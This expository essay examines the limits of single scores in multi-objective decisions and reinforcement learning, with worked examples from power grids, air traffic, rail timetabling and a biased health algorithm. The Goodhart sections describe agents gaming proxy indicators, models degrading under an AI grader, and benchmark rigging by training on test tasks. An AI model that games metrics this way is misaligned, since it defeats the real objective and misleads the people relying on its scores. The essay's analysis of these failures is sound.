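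Adding an option can reverse the order of the existing ones. Decision researchers call this *rank reversal*, and it affects several popular methods. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) gives an example for the analytic hierarchy process, which turns people's judgements into numerical priorities. Two options start with priorities of 0.60 and 0.40, and adding a clearly dominated third changes them to 0.45 and 0.50.

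The remedy is to fix the scale in advance, as *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) proposes for a method that ranks options by their distance from an ideal and a worst case. If the operator always measures loading from 80% to 100% and cost from zero to €100,000, curtailment scores 0.72 and the gas plant 0.66, whether or not the plant abroad is included. The 2020 grid competition avoided this problem by tying its scale to fixed reference points, such as an agent that never acts, rather than to the other entries. A fixed scale still sets a price, in this case €3,333 a point, so someone has to check that it is reasonable.

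Fixed scales don't help when the score uses ranks, because a rank depends on what else is in the comparison. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models by their average place on accuracy, speed and length of output. Adding a model that was less accurate than all the others changed the order of the original models in 44 of 57 subject areas. In one case, the new model was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, and Claude-3-Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

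Comparing models only in pairs, by majority vote of the indicators, avoids this but can produce circles. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such circles and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also identified conditions under which majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

### The same average with a much worse worst case

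Suppose two systems each run a grid for ten weeks. One falls 10 megawatt-hours short of demand every week. The other meets all demand for nine weeks and falls 100 megawatt-hours short in the tenth. Both have an average shortfall of 10 megawatt-hours a week, but the second may have left a city without power long enough for hospitals to run out of backup fuel.

Whether a score reflects this depends on whether the evaluator averages the weeks before or after scoring them. Suppose the harm in a week is the square of that week's shortfall. If the evaluator averages the shortfalls and then squares the average, both systems score 10² = 100. Squaring each week's shortfall before averaging gives 100 for the steady system and 1,000 for the erratic one. If x is the weekly shortfall, u is the scoring rule (here, squaring) and E is the average, the first method calculates u(E[x]) and the second calculates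 E[u(x)].

A weighted sum gives the same value whether you score each result and then average the scores, or average the results and then score that average. Neither changing the order nor changing the weights can therefore distinguish two systems that have the same average results but different individual results. Distinguishing them requires a nonlinear score applied to each result before averaging.

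Whether to average outcomes before scoring them or score each run and then average depends on who bears the consequences. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* uses the example of commuting. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones and the average journey matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each day needs its own score. On a grid, fuel costs add up over the year and can sensibly be averaged first, but a blackout harms the people in it regardless of how well other weeks went. Scoring each run separately also complicates training, because standard reinforcement learning relies on splitting the total reward into present and future parts, which doesn't work with a nonlinear score.

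Evaluators can also report a *risk measure*, which describes the worst results directly. One common choice, conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst cases. Over the worst tenth of weeks, it is 10 megawatt-hours for the steady system and 100 for the erratic one. But severe failures are rare. With 24 test scenarios, as in the grid competitions, the worst tenth is two or three weeks, so the figure depends heavily on which weeks the organisers included.

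Averages can also hide unusual strengths. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) adds an imaginary model to TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. The imaginary model comes sixth on every dataset, yet it can finish first overall by average rank. It is a good choice if one model must do everything. But a grid operator who could switch between winter and summer systems would do better with two specialists, and the overall ranking would not help to find them.

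### When the indicator becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. It applies even to a single indicator.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose an agent's indicator equals its true quality plus an unrelated error, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer tests ten agents and picks the one with the highest indicator, that agent's indicator will on average be 22 points above a typical agent's, but its true quality will be only 11 points above. For the best of 1,000 agents, the figures are 46 and 23 points. The larger search finds a better agent but also doubles the overstatement, because picking the highest indicator favors large errors as well as high quality.

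The damage is greater when an agent can raise the indicator by doing something that harms the objective. In the 2023 competition, curtailment stood in for emissions, and an agent could improve its curtailment score by paying a gas plant, which caused more emissions. The better an agent optimises such an indicator, the more it harms the objective. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats the gap between a proxy and the intended goal as one of the basic sources of misalignment in AI, and gives the example of predictive policing systems that rely on biased arrest records.

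Montero and colleagues' experiments show how large the effect may be. They trained their models on the AI grader's criteria and checked them every 50 steps on the separate medical test, whose scoring had been validated against doctors' preferences. With averaged criteria, the largest model's score peaked at 0.207 and fell to 0.042 by step 300. With the soft minimum, it fell only from 0.254 to 0.217. The results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers didn't isolate the cause of the decline, so Goodhart's law is a likely but unproven explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who kept training without checking a separate test would have ended up with a much worse model.

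Developers can also target a test by training on its questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages the scores, and 22 if it uses each model's average win rate against the others. These calculations show what is possible and are not evidence that anyone has done it. The win rate is the hardest to rig, but when there are no ties it gives the same order as average rank, the rule that reversed so many pairs when a weak model joined the list.

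Changing the formula is at best a partial remedy for Goodhart's law, because every formula depends on the indicators put into it. A constraint on a bad indicator just makes the agent satisfy that indicator. Rules that concentrate on the lowest score are particularly vulnerable, because that score may come from a faulty measurement. When Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's grades with random noise, that criterion had 2.1 times its equal share of influence under a strict minimum and 1.2 times under the soft minimum.

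It is more effective to improve the indicator and to keep a separate measure that isn't used in training. For the grid, a better indicator would estimate the emissions of each action instead of counting curtailed wind power. The estimate would need a model of which plants fill the gap when a wind farm produces less, and an agent that trains on it for long enough may learn to exploit that model's errors too.

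## Could a better single score solve the problem?

Most of the failures described so far come from particular formulas or poor indicators. A defender of single scores can accept all these criticisms and reply that engineers should write a better score. A famous theorem supports this reply, as does long practice in interviewing decision-makers and in pricing things that are not sold in any market.

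### The theorem behind a single number

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one number can represent a person's preferences among uncertain prospects. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply their four conditions to AI systems. For a grid operator comparing plans, the conditions are roughly these:

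- *Completeness*: given any two plans, the operator prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view is not allowed.
- *Transitivity*: an operator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: an operator who prefers A to B still prefers A when a coin toss decides between that plan and some third plan C, as long as C and the odds are the same in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

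The theorem states that preferences meet these conditions if and only if each possible result can be given a number, its *utility*, so that the operator always prefers the plan with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

A utility function is much easier to defend as a single score than a weighted sum. It scores each result as a whole, so it can be any nonlinear function of the indicators. For example, it can treat one shortfall of 100 megawatt-hours as far worse than ten shortfalls of 10 megawatt-hours each. Adding a third option also never reverses the order of the first two.

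Continuity also provides a way to measure utility. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, developed this into *multi-attribute utility theory*, which calculates a plan's utility from interviews. The plans in the previous section scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on safety and cost. An interviewer asks the operator to choose between the first plan for certain and a gamble that gives 10 on both objectives with probability p and 0 on both otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the operator has no preference. If this happens at p = 0.2, the first plan has a utility of 0.2. The same question about the second plan might give 0.1.

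If the operator's attitude to gambles on safety doesn't depend on the cost, and the reverse also holds, the utility of any plan is

utility = 0.2 × s + 0.1 × c + 0.7 × s × c

Here s and c are the separate utilities of the safety and cost scores, each from 0 to 1, and the 0.7 makes a perfect plan worth exactly 1. If s and c rise in proportion to the scores, the compromise (4, 4) gets 0.232, more than either extreme. We can therefore use this single number to choose a plan that we could not choose with any weighted sum.

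The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem for groups, which *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates. If each member's preferences and the group's preferences meet the four conditions, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. This sum combines utilities instead of raw indicators, and the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

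### Putting a price on lives and emissions

Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the common unit. Analysts assign a value in euros to a small reduction in the risk of death, or to a tonne of carbon dioxide, and add it to the ordinary costs. Many people find this distasteful, but refusing to do it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a railway spends €10 million on a signalling upgrade that prevents one death, while every €1 million spent on level crossings would prevent one. The same €10 million spent on crossings would prevent ten. If departments don't use a common price, their spending per life saved can differ this much without anyone noticing.

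A price can also bring in objectives that the operator's accounts leave out. In the example of the overloaded line, the gas plant was a better choice than curtailing the wind farm if a percentage point of loading was worth more than €6,667. An illustrative carbon price of €100 a tonne raises that threshold to €9,667, because using the gas plant causes 90 tonnes more emissions.

The method is most convincing for small changes. The payment people would accept for an extra one-in-a-million risk of death is very weak evidence of what would compensate a town for a near-certain disaster, so analysts can't get the second figure by multiplying the first.

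### "Reward is enough" and its critics

In *Reward is enough* (2021), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a more ambitious case, which AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarises as the claim that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities. They imagine an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They accept that agents can have several objectives, but argue that one reward can represent weighted combinations of them, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will also cover the special cases. Sutton had put it more bluntly after a talk on multi-objective learning in 2015, when he said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

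Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is a special case of several, so an agent that can handle several rewards can also handle one. Merging several rewards into one, however, discards information. For example, if fuel prices rise, a self-driving car trained on a merged reward must learn again, but one that has already learned policies for many trade-offs can switch immediately. They also found the pebble collector alarming, since an agent that cares only about pebbles has no reason to respect anything else. In an example closer to the power grid, they describe software that trades a household's self-generated electricity and learns to manipulate the market or submit bluff bids because doing so is profitable.

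These objections are not equally strong. The bluffing software is missing an objective, and its designers could add a penalty for manipulation to the same single reward. The fuel example is better, but it concerns when to merge the objectives. Vamplew and colleagues also want a utility function to choose among policies, but they want the agent to learn about each objective before that function combines them. They concede that their practical points don't refute a theoretical hypothesis about intelligence.

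By 2025, Silver and Sutton had moved towards this position. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they expected agents to build a reward from many measured signals, such as costs, error rates and climate metrics, and to adapt it as users respond. A health assistant, for instance, could combine a user's wish to stay fit with their vital signs. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* likewise describes reward functions that change over time to match users' preferences. This largely solves the problem in the fuel example, because the mix can change when prices do. It works best when one user gives the feedback, as with a health assistant but not a power grid.

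### Preferences that no number can represent

Some preferences don't meet the theorem's conditions. For example, an operator might rank plans lexicographically, comparing them on safety first and using savings only to break ties. If safety and savings both vary continuously, no single number can represent this ordering, a result usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu.

Suppose such a score existed. At each level of safety, take one plan that saves nothing and one that saves €1. The second must score higher, so there is a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because every plan at the higher level must outscore every plan at the lower one. Each gap contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so every safety level would have a fraction of its own. But a continuous safety scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the score can't exist.

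The condition that fails is continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows this with an outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Suppose the operator sees a blackout this way and must choose between a cheap plan and an expensive but safe one. The operator prefers the expensive plan if the cheap one carries any risk of a blackout, and prefers the cheap plan if it carries none. Continuity requires some level of risk at which the two plans are equally good, but there is no such level. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences meeting the other three conditions can still be represented numerically, but by an ordered list of numbers. Lists are compared by their first entries, and later entries only break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this result to agents that make a sequence of decisions.

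The proof is sound, but very few people want the preferences it describes. An operator with those preferences would spend any sum to cut the risk of a blackout by one in a trillion. Almost any two actions on a real grid differ slightly in risk, so cost would almost never affect the choice. The result also depends on safety being continuous. If the operator measures loading in whole percentage points, knows the results for certain and never considers a plan costing €1 million or more, then a single score that adds €1 million per point of loading to the plan's cost reproduces the lexicographic ordering exactly.

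Operators more often want a cap on risk, and a cap can break independence. Suppose a rule picks the cheapest plan with an average blackout risk of at most 1% a year. Plan A has a risk of 1% and costs €5 million. Plan B costs €1 million but has a risk of 2%, so the rule picks A. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and plan C, which has no risk and costs €3 million. With A, the average risk is 0.5% and the average cost is €4 million. With B, they are 1% and €2 million. Both risks are within the cap, so the rule now picks B.

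Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind, and another in which a cap violates continuity. A defender of utility theory would object to the cap, since it is odd for a coin toss to make a dangerous plan acceptable. A regulator responsible for many grids could answer that a limit on an average works this way. Whichever of them is right, an engineer who imposes the cap can't rely on the theorem.

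### Goals that a step-by-step reward cannot express

Preferences that meet all four conditions still may not fit the kind of reward that reinforcement learning normally uses, a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues showed that the four conditions guarantee a looser kind of reward, the change in utility from the latest step, which can depend on the whole history. They proved that a Markov reward needs a fifth condition. Roughly, putting the same step before two possible futures may change the preference between them only by weakening it by a fixed factor.

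A single reward score can't capture the goal of testing a backup generator exactly once a day, in either the morning or the evening, if the state records only the time of day. Let m be the extra reward for testing in the morning and e the extra reward for testing in the evening. If testing only in the morning is optimal, m can't be negative and e can't be positive. If testing only in the evening is also optimal, m can't be positive and e can't be negative. Both must therefore be zero, which makes testing twice or never just as good as testing once.

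Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such goals exist, using an example with this structure and another in which an agent may move in any direction but must never change it. They also wrote algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. The problem therefore isn't limited to contrived examples, though operators' goals may not resemble random ones.

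Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, such a reward cannot express strict (lexicographic) priorities among objectives, caps, judging a policy by its worst objective, or counting how many targets it meets.

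Their result concerns the ranking of all policies. If only the best policy matters, then for any fixed policy that never acts at random, some Markov reward singles it out, but a designer would have to know that policy already. Skalse and Abate chose the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

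Pitis found a further obstacle when objectives discount the future at different rates. In his example, playing today is worth 0.5 and working today is worth 0.3, but with each day of delay, play loses half its value and work loses only 10%. Adding the two gives 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing once and then always working, and 1.00 for always playing. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it always plays, which has the lowest total. A grid operator who weighs this month's savings against maintenance that brings benefits over decades could keep postponing the maintenance in the same way.

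Pitis proved that no Markov reward can combine such objectives consistently in general, then showed that adding information to the state, with one more parameter per objective, solves the problem. The generator goal can be handled similarly, by recording in the state whether the agent has already run the test. Extra memory doesn't help with a strict lexicographic ordering or a cap on average risk, because those break the original four conditions. These results mainly limit the rewards that engineers can use in training. An evaluator can still score a complete run after it ends, as the grid competitions did.

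### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Completeness is the condition that philosophers dispute most. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Neither option seems better to him. The options might be equal, and philosophers test this with the *small-improvement argument*. If they are equal, then slightly improving one, say by letting the student contribute a little more to the war, should make him prefer it. If he still has no preference, the options weren't equal, and Wang calls them *incommensurable*.

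The same can happen when a grid operator has money either to protect one district from rare blackouts or to cut emissions, and prefers neither project. Reducing the price of one by €1,000 probably wouldn't settle the choice. But any utility function must score one project higher or score them equally, so if the projects are incommensurable, no utility function is correct. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that anyone who writes down a reward has already ruled out incommensurable values, and they recommend being open to other ways of describing goals.

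One reply is that one project is better but the operator doesn't know which. Two large jars of coins can look so equally full that you can't tell which has more, even after adding a coin to the first, yet each contains a definite number of coins. Perhaps the projects also have a definite order that is hard to see. Wang answers that the student's choice would stay hard even if he knew exactly what each option would achieve, and notes that most philosophers working on the subject agree. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that people don't know the consequences, but a weaker one to the claim that they don't know how much each consequence matters, which Wang rejects without argument.

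Another reply is that "better overall" may be vague, like "tall", so that several sets of weights are equally acceptable and each gives a complete ranking. Wang leaves this possibility open. If it is right, an evaluator can still trust any comparison that comes out the same under every acceptable set of weights. In the 2023 grid competition, this would settle the order of the second and third agents but not the order of the top two.

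The small-improvement argument shows that people's stated preferences are often incomplete, but whether the values behind them are incommensurable remains open. The distinction matters less to an engineer than it may seem, because on any of these accounts a precise score contains judgements that the operator has not made.

Separating the objectives doesn't show which choices are hard either. Wang notes that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on a Pareto front, although nobody would find it hard to choose between them.

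### No score, an unknown score, or nobody entitled to choose it

The proofs establish that no adequate single score exists for strict lexicographic orderings, some caps on average risk, and incomplete preferences. But an operator who won't spend without limit on tiny safety gains doesn't have a strict lexicographic ordering, and one who accepts the independence axiom can replace a risk cap with a fixed penalty per unit of risk. For ordinary trade-offs on a grid, critics who claim that no adequate score exists must therefore rely mainly on incommensurability, which the arguments so far don't settle.

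It is easier to show that people often can't know the right score in advance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes preferences among all possible results, so it can't supply missing ones, and an interviewer can ask only about cases that someone has thought of. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure of the environment may be unable to write one. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot escaping into an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's life against production. They would have the system defer to a human or shut down safely if there is time. These arguments are convincing for unusual situations, but much less so for routine tasks such as Swissgrid's automated purchases of control energy, where similar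 decisions recur and the main remaining objective is already measured in euros.

Even if engineers could write a good score, they may not have the authority to choose it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns one decision-maker, and Harsanyi's doesn't specify how much weight each person should get. Keeney writes in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* that the groups affected by an environmental decision typically have very different preferences, and that advantages and disadvantages are usually weighed informally. Wang observes that engineers use test scenarios to tune the weights on safety, comfort and energy use in self-driving cars, and that nobody claims the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk.

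This is the best-supported of the three objections, but it concerns who chooses the score and is compatible with using one. In Wang's example of liver transplants, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules on historical US data, recorded total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances separately, and left the choice of rule to policymakers. One rule scores each patient by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. If policymakers adopted it, that single score would rank the patients whenever a liver became available.

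## Why is fairness hard to fold into a score?

Fairness concerns how results are distributed among people, companies or districts, and sums and averages discard that information. For this reason, researchers in the liver-transplant example recorded regional differences in access separately from total deaths. An engineer can add a measure of fairness to the score, but there are many such measures, and they can rank the same two plans in opposite orders.

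### Two ways to delay three airlines

Suppose bad weather forces air traffic managers to delay flights by three airlines. One plan delays them by 0, 0 and 40 minutes, and another delays each by 16 minutes. A common measure of inequality is the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large group gets everything:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2 × n² × mean)

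For 0, 0 and 40 minutes, two of the three pairs differ by 40, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the sum is 160. With n = 3 and a mean of 13.3, the Gini coefficient is 0.67, the highest possible for three airlines.

| Plan | Delays (minutes) | Total | Largest | Gini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated | 0, 0, 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Even | 16, 16, 16 | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| Even but slow | 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 30 | 0 |

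The concentrated plan scores better on total delay, while the even plan scores better on the largest delay and the Gini coefficient. The two even plans have the same Gini coefficient, although every airline is worse off in the slow one. The slow plan also gets a better Gini score than delays of 0, 10 and 20 minutes, which would be better for all three airlines. A measure of equality can improve when some people lose and nobody gains, which philosophers call the *levelling-down* problem. Minimising the largest delay would mean choosing three delays of 39 minutes over the concentrated plan, even though this adds 77 minutes to the total.

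A nonlinear score can account for how delays are distributed, for example by raising each delay to a power before adding them. A power of 1 gives the total delay, which favors the concentrated plan, while any power above about 1.2 favors the even plan. A single number can therefore reflect fairness, but someone has to choose the power, and traffic data can't determine that choice.

They also have to decide whose delays to compare, and over what period. If the third airline operates 20 flights and the others one each, the concentrated plan delays the third airline by only two minutes per flight, while the even plan delays the small airlines by 16 minutes per flight and the large one by 0.8. If the bad weather lasts three days and a different airline takes the 40 minutes each day, the concentrated plan looks unfair on any single day, but each airline ends up with 40 minutes of delay instead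 of the 48 it would have under the even plan.

### Why air traffic managers keep a simple rule

When European flow managers expect too many aircraft in one area, they ask for a *regulation*, a limit on how many may enter per hour. *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality* (Hoang and Delahaye, 2025) describes how software then lists slots at the permitted rate (one every two minutes for 30 aircraft an hour) and assigns them first planned, first served. The flight that planned to arrive earliest gets the earliest slot, and the others wait on the ground before departure. The United States uses a similar rule, called ration by schedule.

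Airlines and air traffic managers widely accept handling flights in schedule order as fair, because it favours no airline and airlines gain little by giving false information. But it ignores the later effects of a delay, such as a late departure for the aircraft's next flight or missed passenger connections. *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment* (Montlaur and Delgado, 2020) simulated a morning at Paris Charles de Gaulle with 285 arrivals and two hours of halved capacity. Schedule order produced 3,775 minutes of total flight delay, including knock-on delay, while the plan with the least delay produced 2,553.

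They then combined delay and fairness in a weighted sum, measuring unfairness as deviation from schedule order. Accepting less than 4% more delay than the minimum reduced this deviation by 32%. That is a good trade-off if schedule order is the right standard, but this measure automatically gives the existing rule a perfect score, and it compares flights rather than people. Under schedule order, total passenger delay was 589,102 minutes, when 239,594 was possible. However, the plans that put passengers first had at least 3,406 minutes of flight delay and relied on information about connections that the network manager doesn't fully have.

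In *Fairness in Slot Allocation*, Makhtoumi (2020) criticizes air traffic management for its contradictory ideas of fairness. Makhtoumi also objects to slots of equal length because aircraft need different gaps. A large aircraft must stay five nautical miles behind a heavy one but only three behind another large one.

The rule survives despite gains this size because, Hoang and Delahaye explain, Europe values stable and predictable slots over optimal ones. Flight plans and weather forecasts change constantly, and recalculating every slot every 15 minutes would overwhelm airlines and airports with new departure times. *Regulation Zero 2* (2026) adds that systems which assign delays flight by flight typically require operators to re-engineer, retest and recertify old software. Hoang and Delahaye's AI planner keeps the first planned, first served rule and searches for better regulations to feed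 into it. This treats fairness as a fixed procedure rather than something to trade against delay.

### When one airline carries most of the delay

An optimiser that minimises total delay moves whichever flights relieve congestion with the least rescheduling, and those flights may belong mostly to one airline. In an example from Jacquillat and Vaze's *Balancing Reliability, Efficiency and Equity in Airport Scheduling Interventions*, two airlines have 26 flights each, and one has most of its flights at the busiest time. The solution with the fewest moves shifts four of that airline's flights by one period each and none of its rival's. Sharing the burden equally takes three moves by each airline, so the total rises from four to six, and the rival makes three moves to spare the first airline one.

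Their results for a real airport are more encouraging. They took the schedule for New York's JFK airport on 18 September 2007 and moved flights to reduce congestion, using a lexicographic method. After limiting the number of flights in each period, it minimised the largest change to any flight, then the total change, and only then the unfairness between airlines. For fairness, it made the worst-affected airline's average change per flight as small as possible, then the second worst, and so on. In one test, all of the following schedules moved 65 flights by 15 minutes:

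| Schedule | Delta | American | JetBlue | Others | Highest share ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least fair | 1 (0.3%) | 28 (10.8%) | 27 (15.5%) | 9 (2.2%) | 49.7 |
| Chosen without a fairness objective | 10 (3.1%) | 27 (10.4%) | 10 (5.7%) | 18 (4.4%) | 3.3 |
| Fairest | 18 (5.6%) | 14 (5.4%) | 10 (5.7%) | 23 (5.6%) | 1.07 |

The percentages are shares of each airline's own flights, and Delta and American include their regional partners. The three schedules get the same score on total displacement, so without a fairness objective the software picks one arbitrarily. Fairness was the lowest priority, but improving it didn't worsen the other objectives because many schedules tied on all of them. This example covers one day at one airport and assumes that every flight is equally disruptive to move. When Jacquillat and Vaze let the disruption vary by flight, improving fairness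 required a small sacrifice on other objectives.

Fairness added more displacement in a network of airports. In *Optimal network-wide adjustments of initial airport slot allocations*, Keskin and Zografos (2023) treated total displacement and fairness as separate objectives, using synthetic data based on Brazilian airports. The plan with the least displacement put all of it on eight of the 55 airlines. A compromise spread it over all 55 but raised the total by 18.9%. In a version that gave extra weight to avoiding changes at hub airports, the fairer plan raised actual displacement by 82.9%. The solver stopped after two hours, so compromises with less displacement may exist.

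"Eight of 55" also sounds worse than it is. Four of the eight airlines operate about 90% of the flights, and by the published figures they took about 98% of the displacement. That is somewhat more than their share, but a fair plan would also have given them most of the changes. Counting airlines therefore gives a very different impression of the plan than counting flights.

Fairness is also easy to leave out of a multi-objective system. *Multi-Objective Air Traffic Flow Management Through Lexicographic Optimisation* (Dalmau, Gawinowski and Kopec, 2024) ranked delay, knock-on delay and fuel for 8,179 flights over France and Spain. Total delay was about 2,470 minutes when it ranked first and 10,840 when it ranked last. The model had about a dozen possible objectives, including the stability of successive plans, but the paper left fairness between airlines to future work.

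### Letting airlines buy their way out of delay

*A Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (Vazirani, 2018) proposes replacing the planner's judgement with prices. Each airline states what a minute of delay to each of its flights would cost it, and an algorithm sets a price for every landing slot. Each flight then gets the slot with the lowest sum of price and delay cost, and the schedule minimises the total stated cost of delay.

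Suppose two flights want to land at 9:00 and the only other slot is at 9:30. One airline puts its delay at €100 a minute and the other at €20, so waiting would cost them €3,000 and €600. If the earlier slot costs between €600 and €3,000 more than the later one, the first airline buys it and the second prefers to wait. The proposal's great strength is that it uses the airlines' knowledge of which of their flights can wait, which is far better than any planner's.

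Vazirani writes that the issue of fairness "is simply finessed away", since whoever pays waits less. But an airline's bid depends on its budget as well as its need, so a flight full of people on low incomes may always wait, however much their appointments matter to them. Vazirani suggests using the revenue to subsidise landing fees for budget airlines, which would give their passengers cheaper tickets in exchange for longer delays. That may be a good deal for many of them, but only if the subsidy is actually paid.

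Other proposed markets start from the existing rule, which gives each flight a free slot in schedule order, and then let airlines trade. If the second flight holds the 9:00 slot, the first airline can buy it for €1,500 and both gain. If the first flight already holds it, no trade happens and the second airline is paid nothing. Trading can make the allocation efficient in both cases, but the initial rule decides who pays whom, so the question of fairness moves to the choice of that rule.

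### Sharing track among rival train companies

European railways face a similar choice, because EU reforms have separated the companies that run trains from the managers who own the track. When companies want the same track at the same time, the manager must refuse at least one of them. *Towards Equitable Rail Service Allocation Through Fairness-Oriented Timetabling in Liberalized Markets* (Muñoz-Valero, Moreno-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) warns that a manager who maximises revenue may favour companies able to pay more, keep out new entrants and eventually produce a monopoly. The paper also cites interviews in which Swedish timetable planners said they had no guidelines for competing requests, so each planner decided alone. A written measure of fairness would at least make such decisions consistent.

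Their experiment simulated five operators that requested 50 services between them and rated the importance of each. An operator's result was the share of its requests that the manager granted, weighted by importance. The software searched for a timetable with the highest value of

score = revenue × fairness

In one version, fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the operators' shares, after raising each share to the power of 10. This magnifies small gaps, so an operator that gets 60% of what it requests counts as having about six times as much as one that gets 50%.

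When all five operators were the same size, using this score instead of maximising revenue alone cut inequality from 30% to 2% of its maximum, but it also cut revenue by 60%. Across all the measures and operator sizes tested, revenue fell by between 38% and 63%.

Much of the gain in equality came from making the best-off operator worse off. Averaged over the five published runs, the worst-off operator's share rose from 29% to 35%, but the best-off operator's fell from 65% to 38%, and the number of trains fell from 26 to 21. Track managers would be unlikely to accept this result, and passengers should object to it too.

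Fair timetables may not have to be this wasteful. In one run with operators of moderately different sizes and a different inequality measure, every operator got between 56% and 64% of its weighted requests. The average share was higher than when the software maximised revenue, but revenue was 44% lower. Other runs with the same settings did much worse, so the search was probably missing good timetables. Nobody has yet tested the method on real operating data.

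### A health algorithm with the wrong target

The indicator used to represent people's needs can also be unfair, as in the best-known case, from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Patients in the top 3% of predicted cost qualified automatically.

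The researchers compared these scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8). The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore scored patients with unmet needs as if they were healthier than they were. Giving equally sick patients the same chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

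Changing the algorithm's target made its scores much fairer. The researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the second. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's maker on a target that combined health and cost. On national data for 3.7 million patients, this target removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score.

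New York regulators called on UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2021, Obermeyer and colleagues published a guide to finding similar errors in other health algorithms. A 2024 US federal rule gave health providers that receive federal money until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools.

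A grid operator could treat poor districts unfairly if it ranked districts for new equipment by how much money customers lose in a blackout. Rich districts would score higher because their businesses earn more, even if a poorer district had more residents who depend on electric medical equipment. Adjusting the score's fairness term would not fix this if that term also measured losses in euros.

### When fair predictions conflict

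A good target still leaves a conflict between definitions of a fair prediction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a risk score can't generally meet three reasonable conditions at once:

- Among people with a score of 30%, the predicted outcome happens to 30% in each group, and likewise for every other score.
- People to whom the outcome happens have the same average score in each group.
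- People to whom it doesn't happen also have the same average score in each group.

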